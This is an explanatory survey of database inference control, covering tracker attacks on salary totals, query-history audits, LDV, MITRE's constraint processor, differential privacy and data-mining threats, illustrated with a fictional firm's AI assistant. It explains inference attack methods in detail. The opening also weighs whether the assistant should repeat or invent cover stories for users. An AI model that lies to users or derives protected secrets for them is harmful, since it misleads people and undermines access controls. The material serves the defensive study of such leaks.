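A manager with HIGH clearance may ask the assistant what the sensor project is building. The assistant retrieves a LOW project sheet that describes a radar and a HIGH memo that describes an infrared sensor. If neither document mentions a cover story, the model has no explanation for the discrepancy and could put the radar in a HIGH report as fact, or treat the two as parts of one system. ATC could attach each document's label and instruct the model to report both versions with their levels. The manager also needs to know the cover story to avoid contradicting it in front of LOW staff.

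For a LOW user, the assistant retrieves only the project sheet and repeats that the project is a radar. The statement is false, but the model has no access to the truth. If it also retrieves the degree records, it may remark that this is an odd team to build a radar. A cover story that convinces people who read one record at a time may fail when a program compares dozens.

ATC could instruct the assistant to say "radar" anyway, but people act on what it tells them. A LOW engineer might order radar parts, and anyone who discovered the lie would have reason to doubt the assistant's other answers, including those about safety. A refusal withholds information without misleading anyone in this way.

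Defenders of cover stories reply that a refusal sometimes gives away too much. If the ground crew at Roswell ask about the cargo and are told that nobody may discuss it, they learn that the flight is unusual. Blaustein and colleagues accept that a system without cover stories can't completely prevent this kind of disclosure. Defenders also argue that governments and firms told cover stories long before they had databases, and that an assistant repeating one from a file is not telling a new lie.

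That reply supports using a few cover stories that an authorised person has written, recorded and checked against the other LOW data, but not letting a model invent them. An improvised lie has to agree with every earlier answer to that user, and preferably with the answers given to the user's colleagues. Holtzman and West cite a 2026 proof by Baldelli and colleagues that standard language models can't maintain both secrecy and consistency. Baldelli and colleagues argue that such models need a private working memory.

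For most questions at ATC, the assistant could say that it doesn't discuss any project's technology. Everybody at the firm already knows that some of its technologies are secret, so they learn nothing new from a refusal. The crew of Flight 007, however, don't know that there is a secret, and a refusal would reveal that there is one.

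## Controls that watch what a user has already asked

Controlled query evaluation and several systems designed for ordinary database queries depend on a log of earlier answers. Researchers recognized the need for a log in the 1970s, through work on databases that release only totals and averages.

### Two totals that differ by one person

Suppose a college lets users ask for total salaries but keeps each person's pay confidential. A common safeguard was to refuse any total that covered too few people. In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed that this safeguard almost always fails. Their example is a college with twelve members, five of them women:

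| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

The database answers a question only if it covers at least two people and leaves out at least two. (Without the second condition, a user could subtract a total for eleven people from the total for all twelve.) A user who knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science asks for two totals:

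- all women: $90,000;
- all women except professors of computer science: $75,000.

The first total covers five people and the second covers four, so the database gives both. The difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary. The user can check that only Dodd fits the description by asking how many people each total covers.

The group in the second question is called a tracker. Jan Schlörer had already described trackers of this kind, which need a new group for each target. Denning and colleagues found a general tracker, a single group that works for everyone. In this college, the seven men will do. Their salaries come to $104,000, so the total for the whole college is $194,000. The user then pads the forbidden question in two ways:

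- all men, plus any woman who is a professor of computer science: $119,000;
- all women, plus any woman who is a professor of computer science: $90,000.

These two totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the total for everyone, $194,000, leaves Dodd's $15,000. The same method gives the total for any other group too small to ask about. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have a general tracker and that it is usually easy to find. Raising the minimum group size far enough to interfere with trackers makes the database useless for statistics, and they concluded that it still doesn't protect the individual records.

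A program that checks one question at a time has no basis for refusing either total, because the second is dangerous only when the user already has the first. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) contrasts databases with operating systems on this point. An operating system can split a complicated operation into separate accesses and decide on each one independently, but a database has to take account of the answers it has already given the user.

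### Keeping track of the totals

An obvious remedy is to refuse questions that overlap too much with earlier ones. Dobkin and colleagues calculated how much protection this gives. Suppose every question must cover exactly ten people, no two questions may share more than one person, and the user knows nobody's salary at the start. The user needs at least ten questions to find anyone's exact salary, so a limit of nine would prevent this. If the database has at least 91 people, nineteen questions are enough to find someone's exact salary.

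But the rule also blocks most legitimate work. For example, a researcher who wants the total for all employees and the total for women is asking about overlapping groups. For this reason, Denning and Schlorer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, dismissed overlap control as of no practical interest.

They thought better of the audit expert, an algorithm by Chin and Ozsoyoglu that refuses a total only if it would complete a calculation. It represents each question as a row of ones and zeros, with a column for each person. The two questions about the women in the college look like this, with the men's columns left out because they are all zero:

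| Question | Cook | Dodd | Flynn | Irons | Knapp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All women except computer science professors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A row with a single 1 means the user could calculate one person's exact salary, so the audit expert refuses the second question. Its refusals don't leak salaries, because they don't depend on the salary values.

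Twelve independent totals would be enough to work out all twelve salaries, so the college can give out at most eleven. After that, it can answer only questions whose answers users could already calculate. An unimportant early question may also block an important later one. The audit expert prevents only exact disclosure of one person's value. It would release the combined pay of Dodd and Irons, although anyone who knows roughly what a student earns could then estimate Dodd's salary closely.

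### Adding noise

Statistical agencies could also make subtraction unreliable by altering the data. According to Ashby and colleagues, the US Census Bureau produced a separate file for the public by taking a random sample of records, removing names and exact addresses, dropping extreme values, and then rounding numbers or inserting bogus records. This worked well for a file that never changed, but in a working database the false values would mislead people who needed the true ones.

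In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that an attacker can use many random questions instead of carefully chosen trackers and solve the resulting equations, if the errors in the answers are small enough. Census staff later tried this on the published results of the 2010 census. According to *Inference Control*, a textbook chapter, the work took a month on four servers and recovered correct data on a little under 20 per cent of the population.

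Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, requires enough noise that changing one person's record can alter the probability of any answer by only a limited factor. The parameter ε sets this limit, and smaller values give more privacy but less accurate answers. An organisation can calculate how much protection remains after several answers, so it can set an overall privacy budget. It still has to track how much of that budget has been used, but it doesn't have to analyse every combination of past questions.

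Differential privacy works much better for salary totals than for ATC's problem. It hides facts about individuals while letting users learn about groups, and ATC's secret is a fact about a group of eleven people. ATC's staff also need accurate records. An average that is off by $200 may still be useful, but a personnel clerk can't work with a record that lists the wrong degree.

### LOCK Data Views

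LOCK Data Views (LDV) was an early attempt to use a query history in a multilevel secure database. Its designers based it on LOCK, a secure computer system whose developers hoped to earn A1, the top security grade. LOCK could force an operation to pass through a fixed series of programs, each with access only to certain types of object. The LDV team put its classification rules into such a series, called a pipeline, so that every answer had to be checked against them.

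The rules included aggregation constraints, which assign a level to a combination of data without changing the level of any item in it. For each query, LDV would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The database prepares the result.
2. LDV compares the result with the constraints.
3. It consults its history files, which record the files that the database has already used to answer LOW users.
4. If LOW users would now have enough to work out protected data, LDV raises a classification. It also updates the history.

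(The 1996 survey says "to compromise LOW data" at the fourth step, which must be a slip for HIGH.)

Suppose ATC has a constraint that a project's staff list and its members' degree records are HIGH together. A LOW user has read the staff list and now asks for the degrees. LDV has three possible responses:

| What LDV raises | What happens to this user | What happens to other LOW users |
|---|---|---|
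| The process running the query | The process becomes HIGH and can no longer send its output to a LOW user | Nothing |
| The result | The answer becomes HIGH, so the user can't read it | Nothing |
| The file of degree records | The user can't open the file | They lose the file too, even if they never saw the staff list |

Raising the classification of the result seems best for ATC because it withholds only the dangerous answer. Raising the classification of the file has the same drawbacks as upgrading it at design time, and people may also lose access to the file while they are using it.

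LDV's definition of "enough" is crude because it relies on a history of files. If all degree records are in one file, that history doesn't show whether a user has read one record or all of them. Motro and colleagues later proposed counting rows, which avoids this problem.

Ashby and colleagues describe LDV as a project to design and build a database, and they give no results from using it. They suggest that it could help even without perfect detection, because people may not attempt an inference if they expect the system to detect it.

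### The MITRE constraint processor

Thuraisingham had outlined a more ambitious design in 1987. It lets a user read data only if the user's clearance is high enough and the user could not work out anything forbidden by combining that data with earlier answers and outside knowledge.

The design builds on query modification, in which software rewrites a question before the database runs it. Suppose the names of people who earn more than $50,000 are Secret. If an Unclassified user asks for all names, the software limits the question to people who earn $50,000 or less. This method needs no record of past questions, but it can't stop a user from combining two answers.

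Thuraisingham therefore added a knowledge base, a store of logical rules and facts that a reasoning program can search. It contains the classification rules, the answers already released at each level, and facts about the world that aren't in any table. For example, it might define a "senior employee" as someone who earns more than $40,000. Without that fact, the program couldn't detect that a list of senior employees reveals something about their pay.

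The rules can depend on past answers. If names and salaries are Secret only in combination, the designer can write two rules:

- once the database has released a name at Unclassified, the matching salary becomes Secret;
- once it has released a salary at Unclassified, the matching name becomes Secret.

The query history here is shared by all users at a level. If an Unclassified clerk asks for all the names on Monday, no Unclassified user can get the salaries on Tuesday. Two clerks therefore can't get around the rule by each asking for one list, but the first person to ask determines what everyone else at that level may see.

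After Thuraisingham moved to MITRE, the team there built prototypes that attached a program called the Constraint Processor, with its own knowledge base, to Allbase, a commercial database from Hewlett-Packard. The processor uses the constraints, the rows the database has already fetched and the stored outside facts to rewrite the query before the database runs it, and then to remove anything from the result that the user shouldn't see.

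Checking every rule for every query could slow the database, so the team built a second program, the Update Constraint Processor, to apply some of the rules when data enters the database. It can apply a rule such as "all salaries are Secret" at that point because the rule doesn't depend on who has asked for what. The team also wrote modules for databases spread across a network.

At ATC, the processor could let a LOW user who has the staff list search the degree records, but leave out the records of the eleven people on the project. The user would still get hundreds of other records, which is more helpful than a refusal. But a user who compared the results with the staff list would notice that exactly those eleven were missing, and could guess that their degrees mattered.

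A 1990 MITRE report used the name Database Inference Controller, which Ford Aerospace also gave to a separate project. The Ford Aerospace system would have estimated the probability of an inference and recommended new classifications to a security officer, but the project ended with a top-level design. The MITRE prototypes ran, but Ashby and colleagues don't report how many inferences the prototypes caught or how much they slowed the database.

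### Detecting inferences in the returned rows

LDV and the Constraint Processor both rely on rules that somebody has written about particular data. *Data Level Inference Detection in Database Systems* (Yip and Levitt, 1998), from the University of California, Davis, describes a more general system that looks for patterns in a user's questions and in the rows returned.

The rows matter because a question may look harmless until somebody sees that the answer contains only one person.

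Yip and Levitt identified five rules that a user could apply to a set of answers. Suppose ATC lets LOW users see names in some answers and salaries in others, but never a name beside a salary. It also hides who works on Project 40. The rules might then work as follows:

| Rule | Example at ATC |
|---|---|
| Subsume | Everyone with a doctorate earns over $60,000, so everyone with a doctorate in cryogenics does too |
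| Unique characteristic | One answer gives the only name of anyone who joined in 1979, and another gives the only salary |
| Overlapping | Only Brook belongs to two groups, and only one salary appears in the answers for both |
| Complementary | One answer lists everyone in Building 2, and another lists everyone there who isn't on Project 40 |
| Functional dependency | Everyone in a junior grade earns the same, so one salary reveals the others |

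The complementary rule covers the trick a tracker uses, but with lists of people instead of totals. A user can also apply one rule to the result of another. For example, a user who finds out that one person in Building 2 works on Project 40 might then deduce that person's salary from the year they joined.

The rules are sound, meaning they never report an inference that a user couldn't draw. Yip and Levitt didn't prove that the rules cover every inference, but they had no example of one the rules missed. In a second paper that year, *The Design and Implementation of a Data Level Database Inference Detection System*, they added a rule for split queries and extended the one for overlapping answers. They also built a prototype to measure performance and described this kind of detection as "inevitably expensive".

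According to the project's own description, *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, the researchers wanted to make inference harder and didn't try to detect every type. A user would then need to ask more questions, and software that looks for unusual behaviour might detect the attempt.

That second step wouldn't help ATC much. A LOW user who reads one staff list and eleven degree records has done nothing unusual, and a personnel clerk may read more than that in a morning. The system looks for conclusions about data in the tables, and it has no rule that connects optics and cryogenics with a cooled infrared sensor.

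### Storage, speed and late detection

Keeping a complete query history was demanding for a computer in the 1980s. For a firm with 10,000 employees, the audit expert's table could contain about 100 million ones and zeros, and processing each new query could take about as many steps. Denning and Schlorer thought the method might be practical for small databases. A modern laptop could store that table in about 12 megabytes and update it quickly, so this method's size limit came from the hardware of the time.

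Faster computers help less when the program must consider every possible combination of answers. According to *Inference Control*, the work often grows exponentially with the length of the query history. The Davis researchers noted that the general problem is NP-complete, since it includes deciding whether two logical expressions mean the same thing. A designer can avoid this by allowing only simple questions or by checking only for listed combinations, but both choices leave some inferences undetected.

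Late detection was partly an engineering problem too. In the usual arrangement that Ashby and colleagues describe, a security officer reviewed the audit records by hand, on a fixed schedule and long after the event. If the officer noticed that somebody had collected too many telephone numbers, the database could still be redesigned, but it was too late to take the numbers back. LDV and the Constraint Processor avoid this delay by checking before they release an answer, but only for combinations that somebody has already thought of. An unexpected combination may still be found only when a person reads the records afterwards, or not at all.

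### How long to remember

Ashby and colleagues list the retention period as a weakness of query histories because a longer period means more data to store. A short period lets a patient user get around a limit on how many records they can read. Suppose ATC allows each LOW user four degree records from Project 40 and deletes history after six months. A user who opens one record every two months never has more than four in the history, and has read all eleven records after twenty months.

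Storage is now cheap enough for ATC to keep the history indefinitely. The slow collector would then be refused at the fifth record, like anyone else, but an honest clerk who opens a record now and then would also eventually reach the limit and stay there permanently. The history lists what a clerk has read, but not what the clerk remembers or wrote down. If ATC deletes old entries to help clerks who have forgotten those records, it also helps a user who took notes. More storage doesn't solve this problem, because both users can have the same history.

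### Users who share their answers

If one LOW user reads the staff list and another reads the degree records, neither user's history shows anything wrong. One person with two accounts can do the same. *Inference Control* adds that even if every user is honest now, someone may later take over one of their accounts.

The answers may also come from different systems. The same chapter describes a British service that analysed doctors' prescriptions for drug companies while hiding the doctors' identities. By 2015 a competing service hid the identities in a different way, and a company that bought from both could occasionally work out what a particular doctor prescribed. Neither service could have prevented this by keeping a complete record of its own customers' questions.

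Within one database, the only sure protection is to treat all LOW users as one person, as Thuraisingham's 1987 design does. This restricts each user more as the number of users grows. In the college with twelve salaries, everyone together would get at most eleven independent totals, however many researchers wanted to use the data. At ATC, the firm's first few questions about a project might use up the allowance for several hundred people who never speak to each other.

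ATC could compromise by combining the histories of people who work in the same office, since they are the most likely to talk to each other. This would catch two colleagues who split the eleven degree records between them, but it would miss two friends who did the same from different buildings. ATC would also sometimes refuse a clerk a record because of what an officemate read last year.

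## Outside knowledge and the limits of inference control

A query history can record everything a database has returned to a user, but not what the user already knew. The LOW user at ATC knew that some infrared detectors need cooling. That fact is in textbooks but not in any ATC table, so a log of the user's queries would not contain it.

### The closed-world assumption

Denning and many other researchers set this difficulty aside by adopting what Ashby and colleagues call a closed-world assumption. An inference then counts only if the database contains both the conclusion and the information a user needs to reach it. A user can still reason from the names of tables and columns, the constraints on the data, the stored values, and any totals or other values that follow from them. A user can also draw inferences from the fact that a record exists, has changed, or has disappeared.

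The assumption leaves out four kinds of knowledge that real users have. People at ATC know what its data means, even where that meaning isn't stored. Some also have specialist knowledge of the business and its technologies, and everybody has common knowledge and common sense. In *Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems*, Lipton and Wong (1984) pointed out that an expert may know of a dependency between two columns that the designer has missed. A designer who used Su and Ozsoyoglu's method could label every listed dependency correctly and still leave a channel open.

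Other people's data is outside the closed world too. Miklau and Suciu (2006), in *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange*, describe how Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. A state insurance body had published patients' records without names but with each patient's postal code, birth date and sex. The voter list for Weld's home city gave the same three details with names, and no one else on it shared all three with Weld. Each database had seemed safe by itself. A user can also find a pattern in one database and apply it to another. Chen observes that a firm can't expect every related database to follow the same security policy.

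One remedy is to write down the outside knowledge. In *Inference-security analysis using resolution theorem-proving*, Rowe started from the facts and rules an attacker might know and used a theorem prover to derive their consequences. Thuraisingham's knowledge base and AERIE's stored facts about backhoes had the same purpose.

Ashby and colleagues, taking the point from Binns, concluded in 1996 that no general solution to the inference problem is possible, because nobody can account for all external knowledge and human reasoning. This conclusion is an observation about what designers can do rather than a mathematical proof, and it does not rule out partial solutions to a more limited problem.

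### Marks's argument from the endpoints

Donald Marks of the National Security Agency proposed such a limit in a 1994 workshop paper, which Notargiacomo (1995) published in *Research Directions in Database Security VI*. He argued that a database only has to check where a user's reasoning starts and ends, without following the steps that rely on outside knowledge.

The argument uses material implication, a weak form of "if … then" in which "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. P doesn't have to cause Q or even be related to it. In a table, P implies Q if every row with property P also has property Q.

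Suppose a user starts from LOW data P and reasons to HIGH data Q, through any number of steps that involve facts outside the database. If every step is a valid implication, then P implies Q. There are two cases when P and Q are both in the database:

- If P does not imply Q in the stored data, no valid chain of reasoning can connect them, whatever the user knows.
- If P does imply Q there, such a chain may exist. The database can't tell, because the link could also be a coincidence.

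A table of four ATC projects shows how this works:

| Project | Leader's doctorate (LOW) | Building (LOW) | Technology (HIGH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Optics | 2 | Infrared sensor |
| 41 | Optics | 3 | Infrared sensor |
| 42 | Acoustics | 2 | Sonar |
| 43 | Acoustics | 1 | Radar |

Both projects with a leader from optics are building infrared sensors, so "optics" implies "infrared sensor", and that link is probably real. "Building 3" also implies "infrared sensor", but only because one project happens to be there. "Building 2" doesn't imply it. If a chain of true general rules led from Building 2 to infrared sensors, it would give the wrong answer for Project 42, so at least one of the rules must be false. ATC can establish this without knowing which rules a user might try.

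ATC would need a trusted program that can read the HIGH column. Marks saw this access as an advantage over attackers, who can search only the LOW data. But he expected the program to find many coincidences along with the real links, and somebody would have to evaluate each rule.

Small tables make this worse. "Acoustics" alone doesn't imply "sonar", but "acoustics and Building 2" does, because only Project 42 matches both. A project number implies everything in its row. In this table, any two LOW columns together pick out a single project, so the program would flag nearly everything. The method can clear more combinations in a large table, where many projects share the same properties.

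The guarantee also covers only inferences that are always correct. A user who knows that acoustics is useful for sonar might guess that both acoustics projects are building sonar. The guess is wrong for Project 43 but right for Project 42, so it still leaks information about Project 42. *On rough sets and inference analysis* (Zhang, 1998) describes a method that accounts for possible implications as well as certain ones. It measures the inference threat directly from the data, without input from a security officer.

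The argument also doesn't cover outside knowledge about a single project. Suppose a larger table has twenty acoustics projects in Building 2, and only some of them are building sonar, so Marks's program finds no implication. A LOW user then sees a delivery of underwater microphones for one of the projects and correctly concludes that it is building sonar. The argument doesn't apply because the user reasoned partly from the delivery, which isn't in the database. The abstract of *Inference in MLS database systems* (Marks 1996) says the method gives the first assurance that outside knowledge doesn't help users get around the controls. The method gives that assurance for general rules, but not for particular facts such as the delivery.

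The method suits tables because every row has the same columns and each column has a fixed meaning. To show that Building 2 doesn't imply "infrared sensor", the program needs a project in Building 2 that is known to be building something else. Free text rarely provides such a counterexample. If a memo about Project 42 doesn't mention infrared sensors, the project may still be building them. The secret may also be missing from the documents, which leaves the program with no endpoint to check.

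### What a program can decide

Even if ATC wrote down every relevant fact and rule, a program might never finish checking whether a secret follows from them. Goguen and Meseguer warned of this, calling the question at best semidecidable. A program can try every possible proof, starting with the shortest, and will eventually find one if it exists. If there is no proof, the program may run forever, and nobody watching can tell whether it will eventually find one.

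ATC requires confirmation that a secret is safe. The program may never provide it, though it will eventually confirm a leak if there is one.

Thuraisingham returned to the inference problem in a 1990 paper on its "recursion theoretic properties". Recursion theory studies which problems a program can solve and how the unsolvable ones compare in difficulty. A set is recursively enumerable if a program can list its members, even if no program can decide for every item whether it belongs to the set. Mathematicians group these sets into degrees by how hard they are to decide.

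The lecture slides *Secure Data Management* cite the 1990 paper and state that, for any recursively enumerable degree, some instance of the privacy problem (a form of the inference problem) is one-one equivalent to it. One-one equivalence means that a program can translate each question about one set into a different question about the other with the same answer, and can do the same in reverse. So some instances are solvable, while others are as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. Other instances fall between the two in difficulty.

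Bhavani Thuraisingham's *My Story* lists the proof that the inference problem is unsolvable among her significant contributions at MITRE. A later research project started from the premise that the privacy problem is unsolvable in general and studied its computational complexity, which the project's abstract on Grantome describes as more important.

For ATC, undecidability is probably a smaller obstacle than missing knowledge. Its tables are finite, and a designer can restrict the rules so that a program always finishes, as the search for second paths does. But the program would still miss the cooled infrared sensor if nobody had entered the fact about cooling.

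### A view that leaves the odds unchanged

Miklau and Suciu tried to define what it would mean for a published view to reveal nothing about a secret. They adapted Claude Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy, under which an intercepted message doesn't help an eavesdropper guess the original. Let S be the answer to a secret query and V the published view. The secret is secure if, for every possible answer s and every possible view v,

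Pr[S = s | V = v] = Pr[S = s]

In words, the reader's odds of guessing the secret must be the same before and after seeing the view. Miklau and Suciu give four examples for a table of names, departments and phone numbers:

| Published | Secret | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Names with departments | The list of departments | All of it |
| Names with departments, and departments with phone numbers | Each person's phone number | A 25 per cent chance of guessing right, if each department has four people |
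| Names | The list of phone numbers | Something about how many there are |
| Names of people in Management | Names of people in Human Resources | Nothing |

Only the last example meets the standard. The second is like ATC's separate tables of names and salaries, and it fails even though the reader can't be certain of any number. The third fails because the length of one list is a clue to the length of the other.

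For a large class of queries, the test depends on whether any single row that might be in the table could affect both the secret and the view. A row for someone in Management can't affect the list for Human Resources, but any employee's row could add a name to one list and a phone number to the other. Checking this for complicated queries is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

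The basic test assumes that each possible row is present or absent independently of the others, so a little outside knowledge can change the result. Suppose a reader knows that Brook works in either Management or Human Resources. If the published list for Management doesn't include Brook, the reader can infer that Brook works in Human Resources. Miklau and Suciu extended their definition to cover such prior knowledge, but a designer still has to specify what the reader knows.

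Almost no useful record about Project 40 would pass this test. The staff list changes the probabilities of the possible technologies, and the project's budget or the building it uses might too. Miklau and Suciu also considered the more practical question of whether a new view reveals anything beyond what earlier views revealed. ATC could ask this before releasing a test report, and accept that the staff list has already revealed something about the technology.

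### Dwork's impossibility argument

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet a formal version of this goal.

Her example concerns a radio presenter, Terry Gross, whose height is supposed to be secret. A database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height with the database but not without it. The database doesn't have to include Gross, so she couldn't have protected herself by refusing to take part.

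The blog post *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015) gives the example of a charity official who lets slip that a man gave twice as much as the average donor. The charity, like many others, then publishes its number of donors and the total they gave. If 400 people gave a total of $60,000, the average gift was $150, so the man gave $300.

Dwork proved the general result with Moni Naor. The proof imagines someone who has seen the whole database and deliberately leaks a coded message:

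1. The leaker chooses a secret about someone and writes it in binary, for example as 1011.
2. The leaker takes answers that the database gives to its users and turns them into a key of the same length, such as 0110.
3. The leaker compares the two digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and publishes the result, 1101.
4. A user of the database gets the same answers, makes the same key and recovers 1011.

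To anyone without access to the database, 1101 looks random. The answers must be hard enough to predict to serve as a key, and a useful database meets this condition because its users learn things they didn't know. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent the attack if they remain close to the truth, because the leaker and the user can still derive the same key from slightly different versions.

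Encryption can achieve something close to Dalenius's goal because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. Dwork points out that in a database the intended reader and the eavesdropper are the same person, so the answers that make the database useful to an honest user are also available to an attacker. ATC has the same difficulty with its LOW users, who need the staff lists and degree records for their work.

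The coded message is contrived. The theorem proves only that, for each way of protecting the data, some piece of outside information would make the answers dangerous, and it doesn't show that anyone will have that information. But the height and donation examples show that such information can be ordinary. The fact about cooling that exposes ATC's project is even more ordinary, because it isn't about ATC.

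### What differential privacy promises

Dwork's response was to change the goal. Users may still learn things about a person, but differential privacy limits how much more they learn because that person's record is in the database. If D and D′ are two versions of a database that differ in one person's record, and M is the program that adds the noise, then for every set of possible outputs R,

Pr[M(D) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in R]

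With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. If an output that would harm someone has a 1 per cent chance of appearing without that person's real data, it has at most about a 1.1 per cent chance with it. This limit holds whatever outside knowledge the attacker has, so nobody has to list that knowledge in advance.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent the inference in the height example. The average for thousands of Lithuanian women is nearly the same with or without Gross, so a differentially private database can publish it fairly accurately. Anyone who knows the two-inch difference can still work out her height. That doesn't break the promise, because they could have done so even if she had stayed out of the database.

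This is reasonable for a survey, where people mainly want to know whether taking part will hurt them. But ATC wants to keep the technology secret however a user might discover it. Suppose a LOW user learns from other projects that teams with specialists in optics and cryogenics usually build cooled sensors, and then hears at lunch who works on Project 40. The user can infer the technology in the same way as Gross's height. Differential privacy would allow this inference, since the general pattern hardly depends on any one record.

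ATC could try to protect the whole project instead of each employee. Project 40 has eleven people, and the limit for a change to all eleven records is e^(11ε), or about 3 when ε = 0.1. A user who began with eight equally likely technologies could then become at most 30 per cent sure of the right one from differences in those records. With ε = 1, which is reasonable for one person's data in many uses, the limit is about 60,000, which gives the project practically no protection.

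A small enough ε would hide the project. But the answers would then be almost the same whoever worked on it, so a manager couldn't use them to find out whether the team had enough engineers.

### When the system supplies the outside knowledge

The closed-world assumption was always unrealistic, but it was easier to defend when few LOW users had the relevant expertise. A payroll clerk at ATC might read all eleven degree records without knowing what cryogenics has to do with infrared detectors, but the clerk's AI assistant can make the connection. Every LOW user with such an assistant now has some of the specialist knowledge that the old definitions left outside the system.

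This matters much less for an infrared engineer, who could have made the connection in 1985, than for the many people who had access to the records but couldn't interpret them. ATC may have unintentionally relied on their ignorance by leaving degree records LOW because most people who read them learned nothing beyond the degrees themselves.

ATC might tell the assistant to answer only from the retrieved documents, but the assistant needs outside knowledge to understand them, including what "cryogenics" means. A stricter rule would require the assistant to support every statement with a passage from a document. That would block "the project is probably developing a cooled infrared sensor", which appears in no passage, but also many useful conclusions that reveal no secrets. Even then, the clerk could ask the assistant which subjects the team had studied and ask a public chatbot what those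 subjects are used for.

On the other hand, the model gives ATC a much better way to look for leaks. Rowe and the AERIE team had to enter their outside knowledge by hand, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal of physics and engineering. ATC could use the assistant's own model to run a test like this:

1. A program with HIGH clearance gives the model only LOW documents and asks what technology each project is using.
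2. The program compares the answers with the HIGH list of technologies.
3. For each correct answer, it asks again without any documents, to see how often the model would be right by guessing.
4. It then removes documents one at a time to find out which ones the answer depends on.

ATC can check the model's conclusions against the HIGH data, which is the advantage Marks identified. A LOW user can't, so one who gets three plausible answers doesn't know which is right. ATC can also find connections that no designer would have thought to write down, and a reviewer can read the model's explanation to see what outside fact it used. That would have helped with the degree records, where the missing fact was simple but nobody had looked for it.

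A successful inference in this test is strong evidence of a leak, but a failure is only weak evidence of safety, because the model might succeed with a differently worded question or one more document. When Marks's check finds no implication, it can rule out a whole class of reasoning, which a test with a language model can't do. A large firm also can't test every combination of documents, so ATC would have to start with its most important secrets.

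ATC learns most from the test about the assistant it runs itself, because the same model would answer its users' questions. It learns less about a user who knows something the model doesn't, such as which project received the underwater microphones, and little about a user who copies the eleven degree records into a more capable model at home. ATC could repeat the test whenever a better model appeared, but it couldn't take back records that people had already copied.

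## Data mining as an automated inference threat in the 1990s

Most inference research in the 1980s assumed a person looking up records to work out a particular secret. A data mining program searches a large table for patterns, such as products that shoppers tend to buy together, and lists the strongest ones, so its user doesn't need to have a secret in mind.

*Knowledge Discovery as a Threat to Database Security* (O'Leary, 1991) gave an early warning about data mining programs, using another name for data mining, "knowledge discovery". *Knowledge Discovery in Databases vs. Personal Privacy*, a 1995 symposium by Piatetsky-Shapiro, O'Leary and colleagues, explained part of the difficulty. If a shop lets someone look up which widgets a customer bought on 7 April 1995, that person can repeat the lookup for other dates and find out how often the customer buys widgets and which brand the customer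 prefers. A permission check that allows every lookup therefore also lets that person learn the customer's buying habits.

Patterns about groups can reveal something about one person. In another example from the symposium, a medical sample shows that nobody with code A or code B has a certain disease, that ten people have other codes, and that there are nine cases. All nine cases must be among those ten people. Although these findings include no names, anyone who knows that a particular person in the sample has code C can infer a 90 per cent chance that the person has the disease.

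O'Leary's own contribution applied the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to data mining. He read them as requiring organisations to get consent from the people the data described and to include mining among the purposes stated at the start. He thought conclusions from mining should generally stay out of the database because nobody could vouch for their accuracy. Any conclusions an organisation kept, he thought, needed the same protection as the original data. The guidelines cover personal data, so they would not help ATC, whose secret concerns a project.

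### The supermarket and the telephone directory

Clifton and Marks (1996) were more concerned with business secrets. In their main example, a fictional supermarket chain called BigMart buys paper goods from a company called Dedtrees. Dedtrees offers a lower price in return for access to BigMart's records of customer purchases, saying the records will help it plan deliveries, and BigMart agrees.

Dedtrees then mines the records. It finds that people who buy cold remedies later buy facial tissue, so it can stock the shops in advance, which helps both companies. It also finds that people who buy skimmed milk tend to buy paper from its rival, Green. Dedtrees offers shoppers 50 cents off skimmed milk when they buy Dedtrees products. Green loses sales and raises its prices to BigMart. At the next negotiation, Dedtrees has less competition and offers BigMart a worse price, and BigMart starts to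 lose customers to other supermarkets.

BigMart had agreed to share every record that Dedtrees used. Allowing only legitimate searches would not have solved the problem, because a single search for products that sell together could find both the tissue pattern and the milk pattern.

In the second case, a company publishes its telephone directory so that callers don't need an operator. A competitor mines the directory to see how many people work on a project and how that number changes. From this it estimates when the product will go on sale and runs its own advertising campaign first. Intelligence agencies had long worried about whole telephone books, but here the useful information comes partly from comparing one edition with the next.

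Companies were also collecting more data in data warehouses, which copy records from several departments into a single database for analysis. *Security issues in data warehousing and data mining*, a panel discussion (Thuraisingham, Schlipper and colleagues, 1998), considered how this affects access rules. Pierangela Samarati of SRI gave the example of a sales department whose managers may read only about customers in California. If the warehouse copies the names of people who made large purchases but not their addresses, it can't apply that rule.

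### A rule that holds a quarter of the time

Mining programs commonly describe a rule by its confidence and its support. Confidence is how often the rule holds when its condition is met, and support is the share of all records in which both the condition and the conclusion are true.

Suppose BigMart's data covers 1,000 shopping baskets. Skimmed milk is in 200 of them, and 50 of those also contain Green's paper. The rule "skimmed milk → Green's paper" has a confidence of 25 per cent and a support of 5 per cent. If only 40 of the other 800 baskets contain Green's paper, milk buyers are five times as likely as other shoppers to buy it. A coupon for milk would then reach more than half of Green's customers.

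Marks's own method for checking a database would not report this rule, because 150 of the 200 milk buyers are counterexamples. Clifton and Marks saw it as a new problem that a rule with 25 per cent confidence can damage a business yet escape existing inference controls because it isn't strictly true. SRI's probabilistic channels could cover such a rule, but the probabilities were hard to obtain.

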